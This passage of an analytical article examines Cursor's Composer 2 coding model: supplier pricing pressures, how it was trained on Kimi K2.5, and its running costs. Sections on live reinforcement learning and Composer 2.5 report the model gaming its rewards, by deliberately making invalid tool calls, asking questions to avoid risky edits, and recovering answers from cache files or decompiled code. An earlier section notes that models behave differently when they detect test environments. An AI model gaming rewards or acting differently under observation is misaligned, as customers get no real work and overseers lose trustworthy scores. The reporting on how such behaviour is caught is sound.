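The last row uses Alderson's estimate. If he is right, Anthropic still loses money on its heaviest subscribers but makes a profit on everyone who uses less than $2,000 worth, which is probably nearly everyone. But Alderson is an outsider, and Anthropic has not published what its models cost to run. The Decoder acknowledged that nobody outside the company knew. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that the investor Tomasz Tunguz remarked on the company's high margin after reading its October 2026 prospectus, which is some indirect support for a large gap between price and cost. That margin covers all of Anthropic's business, including customers who pay full price for every token, so it cannot show what happened on the $200 plan.

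The critics are right that the $5,000 figure greatly overstates Anthropic's losses, but it is a much more accurate measure of Cursor's problem, because Cursor paid for Opus by the token. To let a customer do the same amount of work with the same model, Cursor would have had to pay Anthropic something like $5,000, or $4,250 with a 15% discount, while competing with a $200 plan. That bill would be the same whether Anthropic's own cost was $5,000 or $500. The lower figure is worse for Cursor, because a rival whose costs are a tenth of its list prices can keep its flat plan going for as long as it likes, whereas one that is losing money eventually has to stop.

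### The suppliers raise their prices for businesses

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released leading models that cost more to use when billed by the token, and both took steps to charge business customers those token prices instead of the deeply discounted ones they had offered before, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. If Anthropic's new model was Opus 4.7, the increase came from its smaller tokens, since the same text takes more of them, rather than from a higher list price.

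According to Forrester, Anthropic used to charge businesses $200 a month for a premium user and $40 for a standard one, but switched to a small access fee plus separate charges for all usage. The access fee was $20 for a technical user of Claude Code and $10 for a nontechnical user of its chat product. The change may not apply to every contract, because an undated Anthropic help page describes Claude Code use on Teams and Enterprise plans as drawing on an allowance for each member.

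A business choosing between Cursor and Claude Code would now pay by the token for either one, so Cursor no longer had to compete with a flat price for its most profitable customers. But higher token prices also raised what Cursor paid for every request it sent to those suppliers. The flat plans for individuals, where Cursor was already losing money, stayed in place.

### Windsurf and the risk of losing access

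A supplier that competes with its customers can also refuse to sell to them. In 2025, Anthropic cut off direct access to its models for Windsurf, a coding tool very similar to Cursor, while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself to OpenAI. If the sale had gone through, Anthropic would have been providing its best models to a product owned by its main rival, and perhaps giving that rival a close look at how programmers used them.

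The sale to OpenAI never happened. Google instead hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to its technology, according to Sacra. Windsurf was already looking for a buyer when it lost Claude, so that loss can't be called the cause of its downfall. But anyone running a similar company could see that access to a leading model depended on staying on good terms with its maker.

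According to Bao, Cursor's managers saw Windsurf's treatment and the growth of Claude Code together as a threat to the company's survival. On 5 January 2026, Truell called an all-staff meeting that employees described as urgent. He told them that Cursor had to build its own models and that they should cancel nonessential meetings. Cursor had already released the first Composer in October 2025, so Bao's article must be wrong to date the start of work on Composer to after this meeting. The meeting more likely made an existing project the company's main priority.

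A supplier could also hurt Cursor without cutting it off. Sacra lists price increases, reduced access and preferential treatment of the suppliers' own tools among the risks to Cursor's business. A supplier could, for example, release new models in its own coding tool first, or give its own customers priority when computing capacity was short. Apart from the price increases of 2026, these remained possibilities, but a company that buys a key part of its product from a rival has to plan for them.

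### Why suppliers wanted to keep Cursor

Cursor was also one of its suppliers' best customers. At the end of 2025, it had revenue of $1.2 billion a year and a gross margin of minus 23%, so it was spending nearly $1.5 billion a year to serve its users. Some of that covered running Composer and other direct costs, but much of it must have gone to the makers of third-party models. A supplier that cut Cursor off would have lost a great deal of revenue to other suppliers, since Cursor's customers could switch models from a menu.

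An employee quoted by Bao said Cursor initially accounted for 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. That seems much too high. At the start of 2025, Cursor's annualized revenue was about $100 million and Anthropic's was about $1 billion. Even if Cursor had paid Anthropic every dollar it earned, that would have been only about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue. The employee may have meant a narrower category, such as Anthropic's sales to coding companies. Another employee's claim that both companies knew they needed each other is more plausible.

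Anthropic depended less on Cursor as it grew, and losing Cursor would still have been expensive but no longer a disaster. Fried reported that Anthropic's five largest customers together accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so no single customer came near 40%. Nearly 2,000 customers were paying it at least $1 million a year.

Other suppliers also had reasons to work with Cursor. OpenAI was an early investor in Cursor and once tried to buy it, according to Dotan. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had Truell praise the model on the livestream, and Cursor offered it the same day. Cursor gave OpenAI a way to reach programmers who mostly used Claude, and having a strong model from a second supplier made Cursor less dependent on Anthropic. Google, which sold its own coding tools, invested in Cursor that November.

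The clearest evidence that suppliers valued Cursor's business is that Anthropic kept selling to it even after SpaceX bought it. SpaceX makes Grok, which competes with Claude, so Cursor then belonged to a rival of Anthropic, much as Windsurf would have if OpenAI had bought it. Cursor's price list of November 2026 still included Claude Opus 5.5.

By that time, Anthropic had another reason to be careful about cutting off Cursor, because doing so would have meant a quarrel with SpaceX, which supplied much of its computing. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, and its prospectus puts the payments at up to $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than the US government, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cursor did not have that protection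 in early 2026, when it was setting the price of Composer 2.

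## How Composer 2 was trained

Cursor started with an open-weight model that already worked and learned the last stage of model-building, reinforcement learning, first. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that mastering each stage in order would have taken too long. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training makes well-scored attempts more likely. Cursor says Composer 1.5 used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first Composer. Composer 2 added an earlier stage, continued pretraining, in which the base model learns to predict more text, here mostly code.

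Cassano compared a model to a storage drive with limited space. Cursor only needed its model to do software engineering inside Cursor, so it wanted to use all the space for that.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is the fullest account of the training. It covers the methods in detail but leaves out how much data Cursor used and exactly how the company scored the model's work.

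### Choosing Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model that contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The parameters it uses for a token are called active parameters, and their number largely determines how much computation the token takes.

Further training doesn't change these numbers, so Composer 2 is as large as Kimi K2.5. Specialisation can only save money by letting a model of this size do work that would otherwise need a larger one.

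Cursor also considered two other open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and ran three tests of its own on all of them.

The coding knowledge test, FreshBench, consists of factual questions about programming. Cursor looked for moments when an earlier Composer had needed to read a library's source code or search the web, and turned what it had looked up into questions. In the state-tracking test, the model is given a long series of edits to a file and has to write out the result. The score is roughly the number of characters that would need correcting in the model's answer.

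The last test measures how well a model predicts Cursor's own code, which is private and so should not have been in any model's training data. Each token in the code adds −ln *p* to the error, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that token coming next. A token assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.7, and one assigned 1% adds 4.6.

| Base model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | State-tracking error (lower is better) | Prediction error on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
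|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

Kimi K2.5 ranked first only on coding knowledge. DeepSeek V3.2 had a 15% lower prediction error and a 23% lower state-tracking error. Cursor said it chose Kimi for its generally strong results and other considerations, including how efficiently it ran on Cursor's systems. Running cost therefore probably influenced the choice, but Cursor did not publish cost figures for the three models.

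The tests also don't reliably predict how good a coding agent each model would become. GPT-5.4 had a state-tracking error of 103, worse than all three candidates, although it was a much better coding agent than Kimi K2.5. Cursor ignored the candidates' scores on agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can drastically change how well a model works as an agent.

### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, the model predicts each token in a text from the ones before it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. Cassano said Cursor did this on almost the scale of an original pretraining run, using some web pages as well as code.

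Most of the computing went into training on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens, which covers Composer 2's limit of 200,000. Long sequences take more computing per token because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so training mostly on shorter sequences is more efficient. The last phase was a short round of supervised training on worked examples of particular coding tasks. Cursor also used this stage to train extra layers that help the finished model write faster.

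During training, Cursor repeatedly measured the model's prediction error on the company's own code. The error fell log-linearly, which normally means that each doubling of training brings the same improvement. This pattern is common, and it means that each further gain takes more training, and so costs more, than the last.

Predicting code teaches a model about libraries and common ways of writing programs. It doesn't reliably teach the model to write correct programs, because even carefully selected code contains mistakes that the model can't distinguish from correct code. Cassano said that correctness is the main thing reinforcement learning adds.

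Continued pretraining is expensive, so Cursor tested on a smaller model whether it made reinforcement learning more effective. Cursor gave three copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, different amounts of continued pretraining, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each copy then had the same short supervised training and an identical run of reinforcement learning. The copies with lower prediction error before reinforcement learning scored higher after a fixed number of steps.

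In Cursor's summary of the research, *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush wrote that better base knowledge reliably leads to a better agent. Results from three copies of one model, about 35 times smaller than Kimi K2.5, are weak evidence for "reliably". Training also stopped after a fixed number of steps, so the copies with less pretraining might have caught up eventually. A stronger test would put Kimi K2.5 through the full reinforcement learning run without the extra pretraining, but that would have been very expensive, and the technical report gives no such result.

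The Qwen experiment compared copies of the same model, so the relationship it found between lower prediction error on Cursor's code and a better agent may not hold between models that different companies built in different ways. If it does hold, DeepSeek V3.2 was a better base model than the one Cursor chose.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Each round started with a task from a collection that Cursor built to match what its customers ask for. The model never trained on the same task twice. Later in the run, Cursor picked hard tasks more often, judging difficulty by signs such as how many turns and how much thinking earlier attempts had needed.

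Cursor then starts a separate virtual machine for each attempt, containing the project's code and a full development environment. The model has the same kinds of tools as in the real product, including code and web search. To make the tools behave realistically, Cursor runs a second copy of its servers for training. It deliberately changes a few things, such as checking more strictly how the model fills in a tool request, to teach the model to be more precise.

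The copy has to be close because models can sometimes detect an artificial environment. Cassano said they then behave differently, trying tricks that earn a high score in training but would be useless to a customer.

The model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt is a full agent session, which might have 50 turns and last five to ten minutes. Cursor has not published the number of attempts, but Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the model during these sessions, mentioned 16 and 128 as typical numbers.

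Cursor scores each attempt on whether the code is correct, how concise it is, and whether it follows good engineering practice. Smaller rewards and penalties cover coding style, communication and bad habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. During training, the model developed new habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using only the terminal. Cursor added rewards when it needed to correct such behaviour. In the podcast, Cassano declined to say more about how the main score works.

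Finally, the training compares each attempt with the group's average. It makes the model's choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The next round begins with this slightly changed model.

In practice the rounds overlap. Dzhulgakov said half the capacity would sit idle if the training computers waited for every attempt to finish, so new attempts start while the trainer is still working on earlier ones. The model may change in the middle of an attempt. This makes the updates less exact, because some attempts come partly from an outdated version of the model.

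It also let Cursor run the attempts on smaller clusters in the United States and Europe, although the training itself needed one large cluster of closely connected computers. After each training step, Cursor sent the smaller clusters only the changes to the model, a few gigabytes instead of about a terabyte. When customers were using Composer 1.5 little, Cursor borrowed some of the computers that served it. Cassano said the company had tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, while the largest laboratories had millions.

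Running the attempts and the training on separate systems causes a problem for a mixture-of-experts model. Tiny rounding differences can lead the two systems to pick different experts for the same token, and the training would then adjust an expert that the attempt didn't use. To avoid this, the system that runs the attempts records which experts it used, and the trainer uses the same ones, except where a recorded choice looks implausible.

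### Why Cursor does not divide scores by their spread

GRPO, a widely used method for this kind of training, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Cursor left out the division.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at each of two tasks. On the first, two succeed and two fail. On the second, all four succeed, but two lose 0.02 points for being slightly wordy.

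| | Scores | Difference from average | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the attempts fail | 1, 1, 0, 0 | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| All succeed, two are wordy | 1, 1, 0.98, 0.98 | ±0.01 | ±1 |

With the division, training discourages slight wordiness as strongly as it discourages failure, and 50 times more strongly than it would without the division. This matters more as the model improves, because a growing share of groups contain only correct attempts, which differ slightly in style and length.

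Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had criticised the division for giving too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. They also objected to another step in GRPO, which divides each attempt's effect by its length. If one failed attempt is ten times as long as another, each of its tokens receives only a tenth of the penalty, so the model can learn to write longer answers when it is going wrong. Cursor removed this step too. Long failures are a particular problem for a company trying to offer cheap tokens, because someone has to pay for the useless text.

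Cursor called it crucial to limit these distortions, but it did not publish a comparison with and without them. Liu and colleagues tested much smaller models on mathematics problems, which are very different from coding sessions with hundreds of tool calls.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), however, cites repeated observations that dividing by the spread makes training more stable and lets models learn from fewer attempts. The Chinese company Kuaishou kept the GRPO framework for its coding model but gave extra weight to tasks that the model usually failed, according to *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Cursor's choice not to divide makes sense for a score that combines correctness with many small matters of style. A company that scored only correctness would have less reason to make that choice, since entirely correct attempts would all get the same score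 and there would be no differences to magnify.

### Better on average and at its best

Cursor found that both the model's average result and its best result from several attempts improved during Composer 2's training. This held on tasks kept out of the training and on CursorBench, Cursor's private test built from its engineers' real sessions. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally. If so, the average should improve while the best result stays about the same. Rush took the improvement in both as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems.

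That is possible, but the result could also mean that the model only became more consistent at solving tasks it could already solve. If a model solves a task on 1% of attempts, it has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 97%. To tell the two explanations apart, Cursor would need to give the original model enough attempts for even its rarest solutions to appear.

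The average result matters more to most customers, since they run an agent once and use what it produces. The best result matters for further training, because if every attempt at a task fails in the same way, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

### How self-summaries carry long tasks

A long job can exceed that 200,000-token limit. Many harnesses deal with this by asking a model to summarise the conversation or by dropping the oldest part, but either way the agent may lose something it needs later. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, explains that Cursor made the summaries part of the training.

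When the conversation reaches a set length, the harness prompts Composer to summarise it. The model can think about what matters before writing the summary. It then continues with only the summary and a few facts about the job, such as the current plan and the remaining tasks. If the conversation fills up again, the process repeats. Cassano said that attempts in training ran to millions of tokens this way.

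The final score applies to everything the model wrote during the attempt, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out an important detail and the attempt fails as a result, training makes that kind of summary less likely, so nobody has to specify in advance what a good summary contains.

Cursor compared Composer's trained summaries with those from a carefully written prompt, thousands of tokens long, that described nearly a dozen kinds of information to keep. The summaries from that prompt averaged more than 5,000 tokens, while Composer's averaged about 1,000 from a prompt that was little more than "Please summarize the conversation". Cassano and Rush report that the trained summaries halved the errors caused by shortening the conversation. Cursor set the limit at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens in this test to force frequent summaries, so the benefit may be smaller at the full 200,000, where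 most jobs need few or no summaries.

Cursor's example of a long task is a benchmark problem in which an agent must get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor. An early version of the model solved it in 170 turns. At one point it summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000, listing what it had built, which errors it had fixed, what was still broken and what to try next.

*Self-Sum*, a paper from outside Cursor on agents that learn when to summarise and what to include, also found that trained summaries worked better than fixed rules or no summaries.

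Short summaries also make every later call cheaper. At Composer 2's standard price for cached tokens, resending 100,000 tokens costs 2 cents. If a 1,000-token summary replaces everything except a 20,000-token opening prompt, resending the context costs about 0.4 cents once the summary is cached. Composer also writes the summary at the end of the existing conversation, so most of what it reads is already cached, which would not be true for a separate summarising model.

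### A penalty that falls hardest on easy tasks

A model that earns points only for correct work has no reason to be quick. Cursor therefore subtracts a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here *x* is a weighted total of the tokens in the model's thinking, tool requests, tool results and final message, plus the number of tool calls and turns. The constants *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. Cursor has not published their values.

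The slope of the curve, (1 + kx)^(−q), is the cost of a little more effort. If *q* is zero, the slope is always 1, and each unit of effort costs the same. If *q* is greater than zero, the slope falls as the attempt gets longer. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2(√(1 + x) − 1), which gives these values:

| Effort so far (*x*) | Total penalty | Cost of a little more effort |
|---|---|---|
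| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |

An extra unit of effort adds a tenth as much to the penalty at *x* = 99 as it does at *x* = 0. Suppose the model can finish an easy task correctly with 3 units of effort but uses another 5 on files it doesn't need. Its penalty doubles from 2 to 4, with no gain in correctness. On a hard task, going from 99 units to 104 adds only about 0.5 to the penalty, and the model may need those 5 units to get the work right.

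The formula penalizes effort the same way on every task, whether easy or hard. On an easy task, the model can earn full marks for correctness while each extra unit of effort still adds a relatively large penalty, so stopping there gives the best score. On a hard task, stopping early loses the marks for correctness. A constant penalty per unit would create a stronger incentive to give up, since 99 units of effort would then lose 99 points instead of 18.

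However, the penalty does little to discourage waste late in a long attempt. If the model is already at 99 units, unnecessary steps add very little to the penalty, although the customer pays full price for the extra tokens.

Cursor found that the model learned some efficient habits from the penalty, such as making several tool calls at once. If the model requests five files in one turn instead of one per turn, the harness resends the conversation once instead of five times. For a 20,000-token conversation, that avoids at least 80,000 input tokens, nearly all of them cached.

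### Training on what users do

Cassano said that some of Cursor's tools are hard to describe in a prompt, and that training is a better way to teach the model to use them. Cursor also runs the training sessions on the same computing platform as its customers' cloud agents. According to a 2025 conference summary from AI Engineer, Cursor was building its training system and cloud agents together, so some of the engineering served both.

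Anthropic and OpenAI also have popular coding tools and can train their models in the same way, so Cursor's advantage is mainly over laboratories without such tools. Those laboratories can still get realistic training material from other companies' products, as Kuaishou did by running early versions of KAT-Coder inside Claude Code and other coding tools, but they can't see how a large number of customers react to their own model's work that way.

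The first model Cursor trained on customers' reactions was Tab, its code-completion model, which handled more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified version of the scoring. The model gets 0.75 points if the customer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the customer rejects it, and gets 0 if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for making a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore scores best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

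The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and customers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Customers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

A week after Composer 2's release, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* described a similar system for Cursor's agents. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns customers' reactions into scores, uses them to update the model, and checks the new version on CursorBench and other tests before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers who use Auto can get a slightly different Composer several times a day.

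The published results are for Composer 1.5, so they aren't direct evidence about Composer 2, whose main training used simulated sessions. In a comparison between groups of customers, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. The improvements in quality are small, and Cursor didn't give the number of customers or a margin of error.

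Live training can't replace those sessions. A customer's request normally produces one attempt, so there are no other attempts to compare it with, and a bad attempt wastes the customer's time. The model also has to be good already, or customers won't use it enough to provide feedback. Live training does add real customers, who are much harder to simulate than a computer.

It also gives the model new ways to earn points without doing the work. At first Cursor threw out examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail and get a bad score. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the scoring. Customers would probably have complained about an agent that kept asking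 questions, which is feedback a simulated environment doesn't provide.

Cursor's data also helped train Grok 4.5, the first model that Cursor and SpaceX trained together. SpaceX's AI division released it in July 2026. *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026) quotes Cursor's announcement that the training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data".

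### What changed in Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 model as Composer 2, so Cursor had to get any improvement from better training or a better harness. One change dealt with the difficulty of learning from a single score at the end of a long attempt. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and recovers, that mistake among hundreds of calls hardly affects the score.

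Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct such a mistake directly. Cursor inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's next-token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. Cursor also used this method to improve coding style and communication.

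The other main change was to use 25 times as many synthetic tasks, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. To make one kind of task, Cursor has an agent remove a feature from a working program without breaking the rest. The model being trained has to rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests show whether it succeeded.

Some of these tasks had unintended shortcuts. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file from a Python tool and worked out its format to recover part of a deleted function's definition. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring. Both shortcuts take programming skill, but they let the model earn points by recovering an answer that a customer's project wouldn't contain.

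## Whether the low price reflects a low running cost

Composer 2 may be cheap because it costs little to run, because Cursor sold it at a loss to win users, or because Anthropic and OpenAI charge far more than their own models cost to run. Cursor has not published its cost per token, but outsiders can estimate it because Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, which many companies run, and Cursor's further training did not change the model's size.

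### From rented chips to a cost per token

Most of the running cost is hardware, which companies price by the hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware price ÷ tokens produced per hour × 1,000,000

A hypothetical server that costs $32 an hour and produces 10,000 tokens a second would produce 36 million tokens an hour, at $0.89 per million. If it sat idle half the time, the cost per million tokens would double to $1.78.

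Measured running costs are much lower than Composer 2's list prices. In *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, a test by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, each Nvidia B200 chip cost $1.95 an hour and handled 3,879 tokens a second, which works out to $0.14 per million tokens. Those tokens included eight input tokens for each output token. At Composer 2's list prices, Cursor would charge $0.72 for a million tokens in the same ratio, with no caching.

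The cost depends heavily on how many requests share the chips. To write a token, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory, and it can use each read for several requests. The cost fell from $0.57 per million tokens with four requests running at once to $0.14 with 64, but each customer's text appeared more slowly. A busy service like Cursor can run many requests at once more easily than a small one can.

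SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* gives the cost at different speeds for a newer model with the same architecture. The last column shows the cost calculated from the same measurements at the highest rental price on that page.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million at $1.73 an hour | Cost per million at $2.60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,732 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
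| 50 | 3,449 | $0.14 | $0.21 |
| 75 | 2,265 | $0.21 | $0.32 |
| 100 | 1,510 | $0.32 | $0.48 |
| 150 | 485 | $0.99 | $1.49 |

Composer 2's standard price would cover the cost at up to 100 tokens a second, but not at 150. The fast version would bring in $2.17 for the same tokens, which would cover the cost in every row of the table. Generating tokens faster costs more, which gives Cursor a reason to charge more for speed.

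These figures are only a rough guide to Cursor's costs. SemiAnalysis also published a comparison of two Nvidia chips in which running this family of models cost $0.06 to $0.32 per million tokens, depending on the chip and the speed. But even with the higher rent and chips idle half the time, the cost at 50 tokens a second would be about $0.42, still well below $0.72.

Input is cheaper to process than output because a chip can work on many input tokens at once. The vLLM project (2026), which makes a widely used program for running models, reported 26,200 input tokens and 10,100 output tokens a second per chip on models of a similar design. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, that is about 3 cents per million input tokens and 8 cents per million output tokens. Each request had only 2,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, so a coding agent's long conversations would cost more.

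### Why a trillion-parameter model can be cheap to run

Kimi K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, so it needs about a thirtieth of the arithmetic of a model that uses them all. But the chips have to hold all the parameters in memory, because the next token may need different ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that the model takes up roughly 500 GB at four bits per parameter. That fits on four B200 chips, which would cost $7.80 an hour at the rate in SemiAnalysis's test, even if only one customer were using them.

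#### Drafting several tokens at once

A model normally generates one token per pass through its parameters. In speculative decoding, a small, fast component drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass. The main model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. Because the main model checks every token, the method need not change the quality of the text.

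If the component drafts three tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted once the ones before it have been, the main model produces an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 ≈ 2.95 tokens per pass. The 1 is the token the main model adds itself. The saving is smaller than this suggests, because drafting takes time and checking four positions takes more arithmetic than writing one token. It also shrinks when so many customers share a chip that arithmetic, rather than reading from memory, limits speed.

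According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor trained extra prediction layers to draft tokens for the main model to check. It trained these layers to match the main model's probabilities for each next token, since a draft only helps if the main model would have written the same thing. The report doesn't include how often the main model accepts the drafts or how much money they save.

The hosting company Baseten used a drafting model and four-bit arithmetic to run Kimi K2.5 at more than 340 tokens a second, according to its article *How we built the fastest Kimi K2.5 on Artificial Analysis* (2026). That figure doesn't show how much of the speed came from drafting. Drafting also speeds up only the output, which is 0.6% of Cursor's tokens, although each output token takes far more chip time than a cached one.

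#### Four-bit arithmetic

AI companies often store each parameter in 16 bits. Using four bits instead cuts the memory needed for the parameters to about a quarter and reduces the data the chip has to read for each token. Moonshot distributes Kimi K2.5 with four-bit parameters, so Cursor got that saving with the base model.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, can also do the arithmetic itself in a four-bit format called NVFP4. In the SemiAnalysis test, switching from Moonshot's format to NVFP4 on the same chips cut the cost from $0.40 to $0.15 per million tokens at 40 tokens a second for each user. Across the speeds SemiAnalysis compared, from 32 to 100 tokens a second, the switch cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.7.

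Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so NVFP4 groups numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block a scale that stretches or shrinks those values to fit. The standard format also has one scale for a whole table of numbers. Cursor found that this shared scale made its reinforcement learning unstable and gave each token its own scale instead.

Cursor used four-bit arithmetic in the part of training that has to match how the model runs. According to the technical report, it did this to help the finished model run fast. Together AI, a cloud company, says it has supplied Blackwell hardware for Cursor's live service. Cursor therefore probably also uses four-bit arithmetic when it runs Composer 2 for customers.

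Cursor also writes some of the low-level software that runs on these chips. The usual way to run a mixture-of-experts model is to sort tokens by expert, which is inefficient when generating only a few tokens at once. *Better MoE model inference with warp decode* (Wright, Cassano and Zhang) describes a method that skips the sorting. In a test on B200 chips, it generated text 1.84 times as fast. The test used a model similar to Qwen 3, not Composer 2, and sorting is still better for processing input and for large batches.

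#### Reusing cached input

Caching probably matters more to a coding agent's costs than any of this. To reuse earlier computation, the hosting company has to keep the results in memory and send the next request to a server that can access them. Cloudflare, which also hosts Kimi K2.5, lets developers label requests from the same session for this reason (Cloudflare, 2026).

The SemiAnalysis cost tests used separate requests of about 8,000 input tokens, much shorter than typical coding-agent requests. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, which draws on 393 recorded Claude Code sessions, the median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) reported that more than 95% of the input in such sessions was already cached.

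With 95% of its input cached, that median request would cost a customer about 3.2 cents at Composer 2's standard prices, including 2.7 cents for cached tokens. Whether Composer 2 makes money therefore depends mainly on whether serving cached tokens costs Cursor less than the $0.20 per million it charges. Serving them does cost something, because they take up memory that other customers could use, and the model still has to refer back to them for every new token.

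Cursor can also change the harness to make better use of the cache. Yee's *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* describes changes from September 2026, including better cache reuse, shorter instructions and loading tools only when the agent needs them. Together, the changes cut users' token costs by 7%. That saving is small compared with the one from four-bit arithmetic, but it came six months after Composer 2's release, when Cursor had presumably already made the easier improvements.

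### Training is a separate bill

None of these figures include the cost of creating the model. Moonshot paid for Kimi K2.5's original training, but Cursor still had to pay for the continued pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Cursor pays for training once, but its running costs rise with every token customers use. Composer 2 could therefore earn more than its running cost on every request and still lose money overall. Training and serving also share some hardware, because Cursor used chips for training when customers weren't keeping them busy. This reduces the cost of idle chips, but makes it harder to say how much of the hardware bill comes from serving Composer 2's customers.

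### What other companies charge for Kimi K2.5

Another way to check the price is to compare it with what providers charge for unmodified Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's price list for Kimi and Fireworks' *Serverless Pricing* give identical prices for the model. The last column uses Cursor's spring 2026 mix of tokens, with cache writes counted as new input.

| Per million tokens | Input | Cached | Output | In Cursor's mix |
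|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot and Fireworks) | $0.60 | $0.10 | $3.00 | $0.17 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Fireworks) | $0.95 | $0.16 | $4.00 | $0.26 |

Composer 2's input and output tokens cost 17% less than those of Kimi K2.5, the model it is based on, but its cached tokens cost twice as much. For a coding agent's usual mix of tokens, Composer 2 costs over 40% more.

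Fifteen companies sell Kimi K2.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The cheapest, DeepInfra, charges $0.45 for input and $2.25 for output. Nebius sells a version that writes about 390 tokens a second at the same input and output prices as standard Composer 2. Composer 2 Fast cost three times as much.

Anyone with enough chips can offer the model, so a company that charged far more than its costs would probably lose customers to competitors. Among the fifteen companies that offer it, the highest price is only about 1.3 times the lowest, assuming three input tokens for every output token. Some may be selling at a loss to grow, but it is less likely that all of them are, especially since the measured running costs are well below their prices.

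The prices don't follow running costs exactly, though. Fireworks charges 58% more for Kimi K2.6's input and a third more for its output than for Kimi K2.5's, although both models have the same architecture and should cost about the same to run. It can presumably charge more because K2.6 is a better model. Cursor could have done the same with Composer 2, which it had trained specially for coding, but chose not to in its headline prices.

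### Was the price a subsidy?

For a coding agent's usual mix of tokens, Cursor charged more for Composer than Moonshot and Fireworks charged for the same underlying model. If Cursor was selling below cost, its prices should have been lower than theirs. Its gross margin also improved in early 2026 as use of Composer grew, whereas selling below cost should have made the margin worse. Growing corporate revenue may explain part of the improvement.

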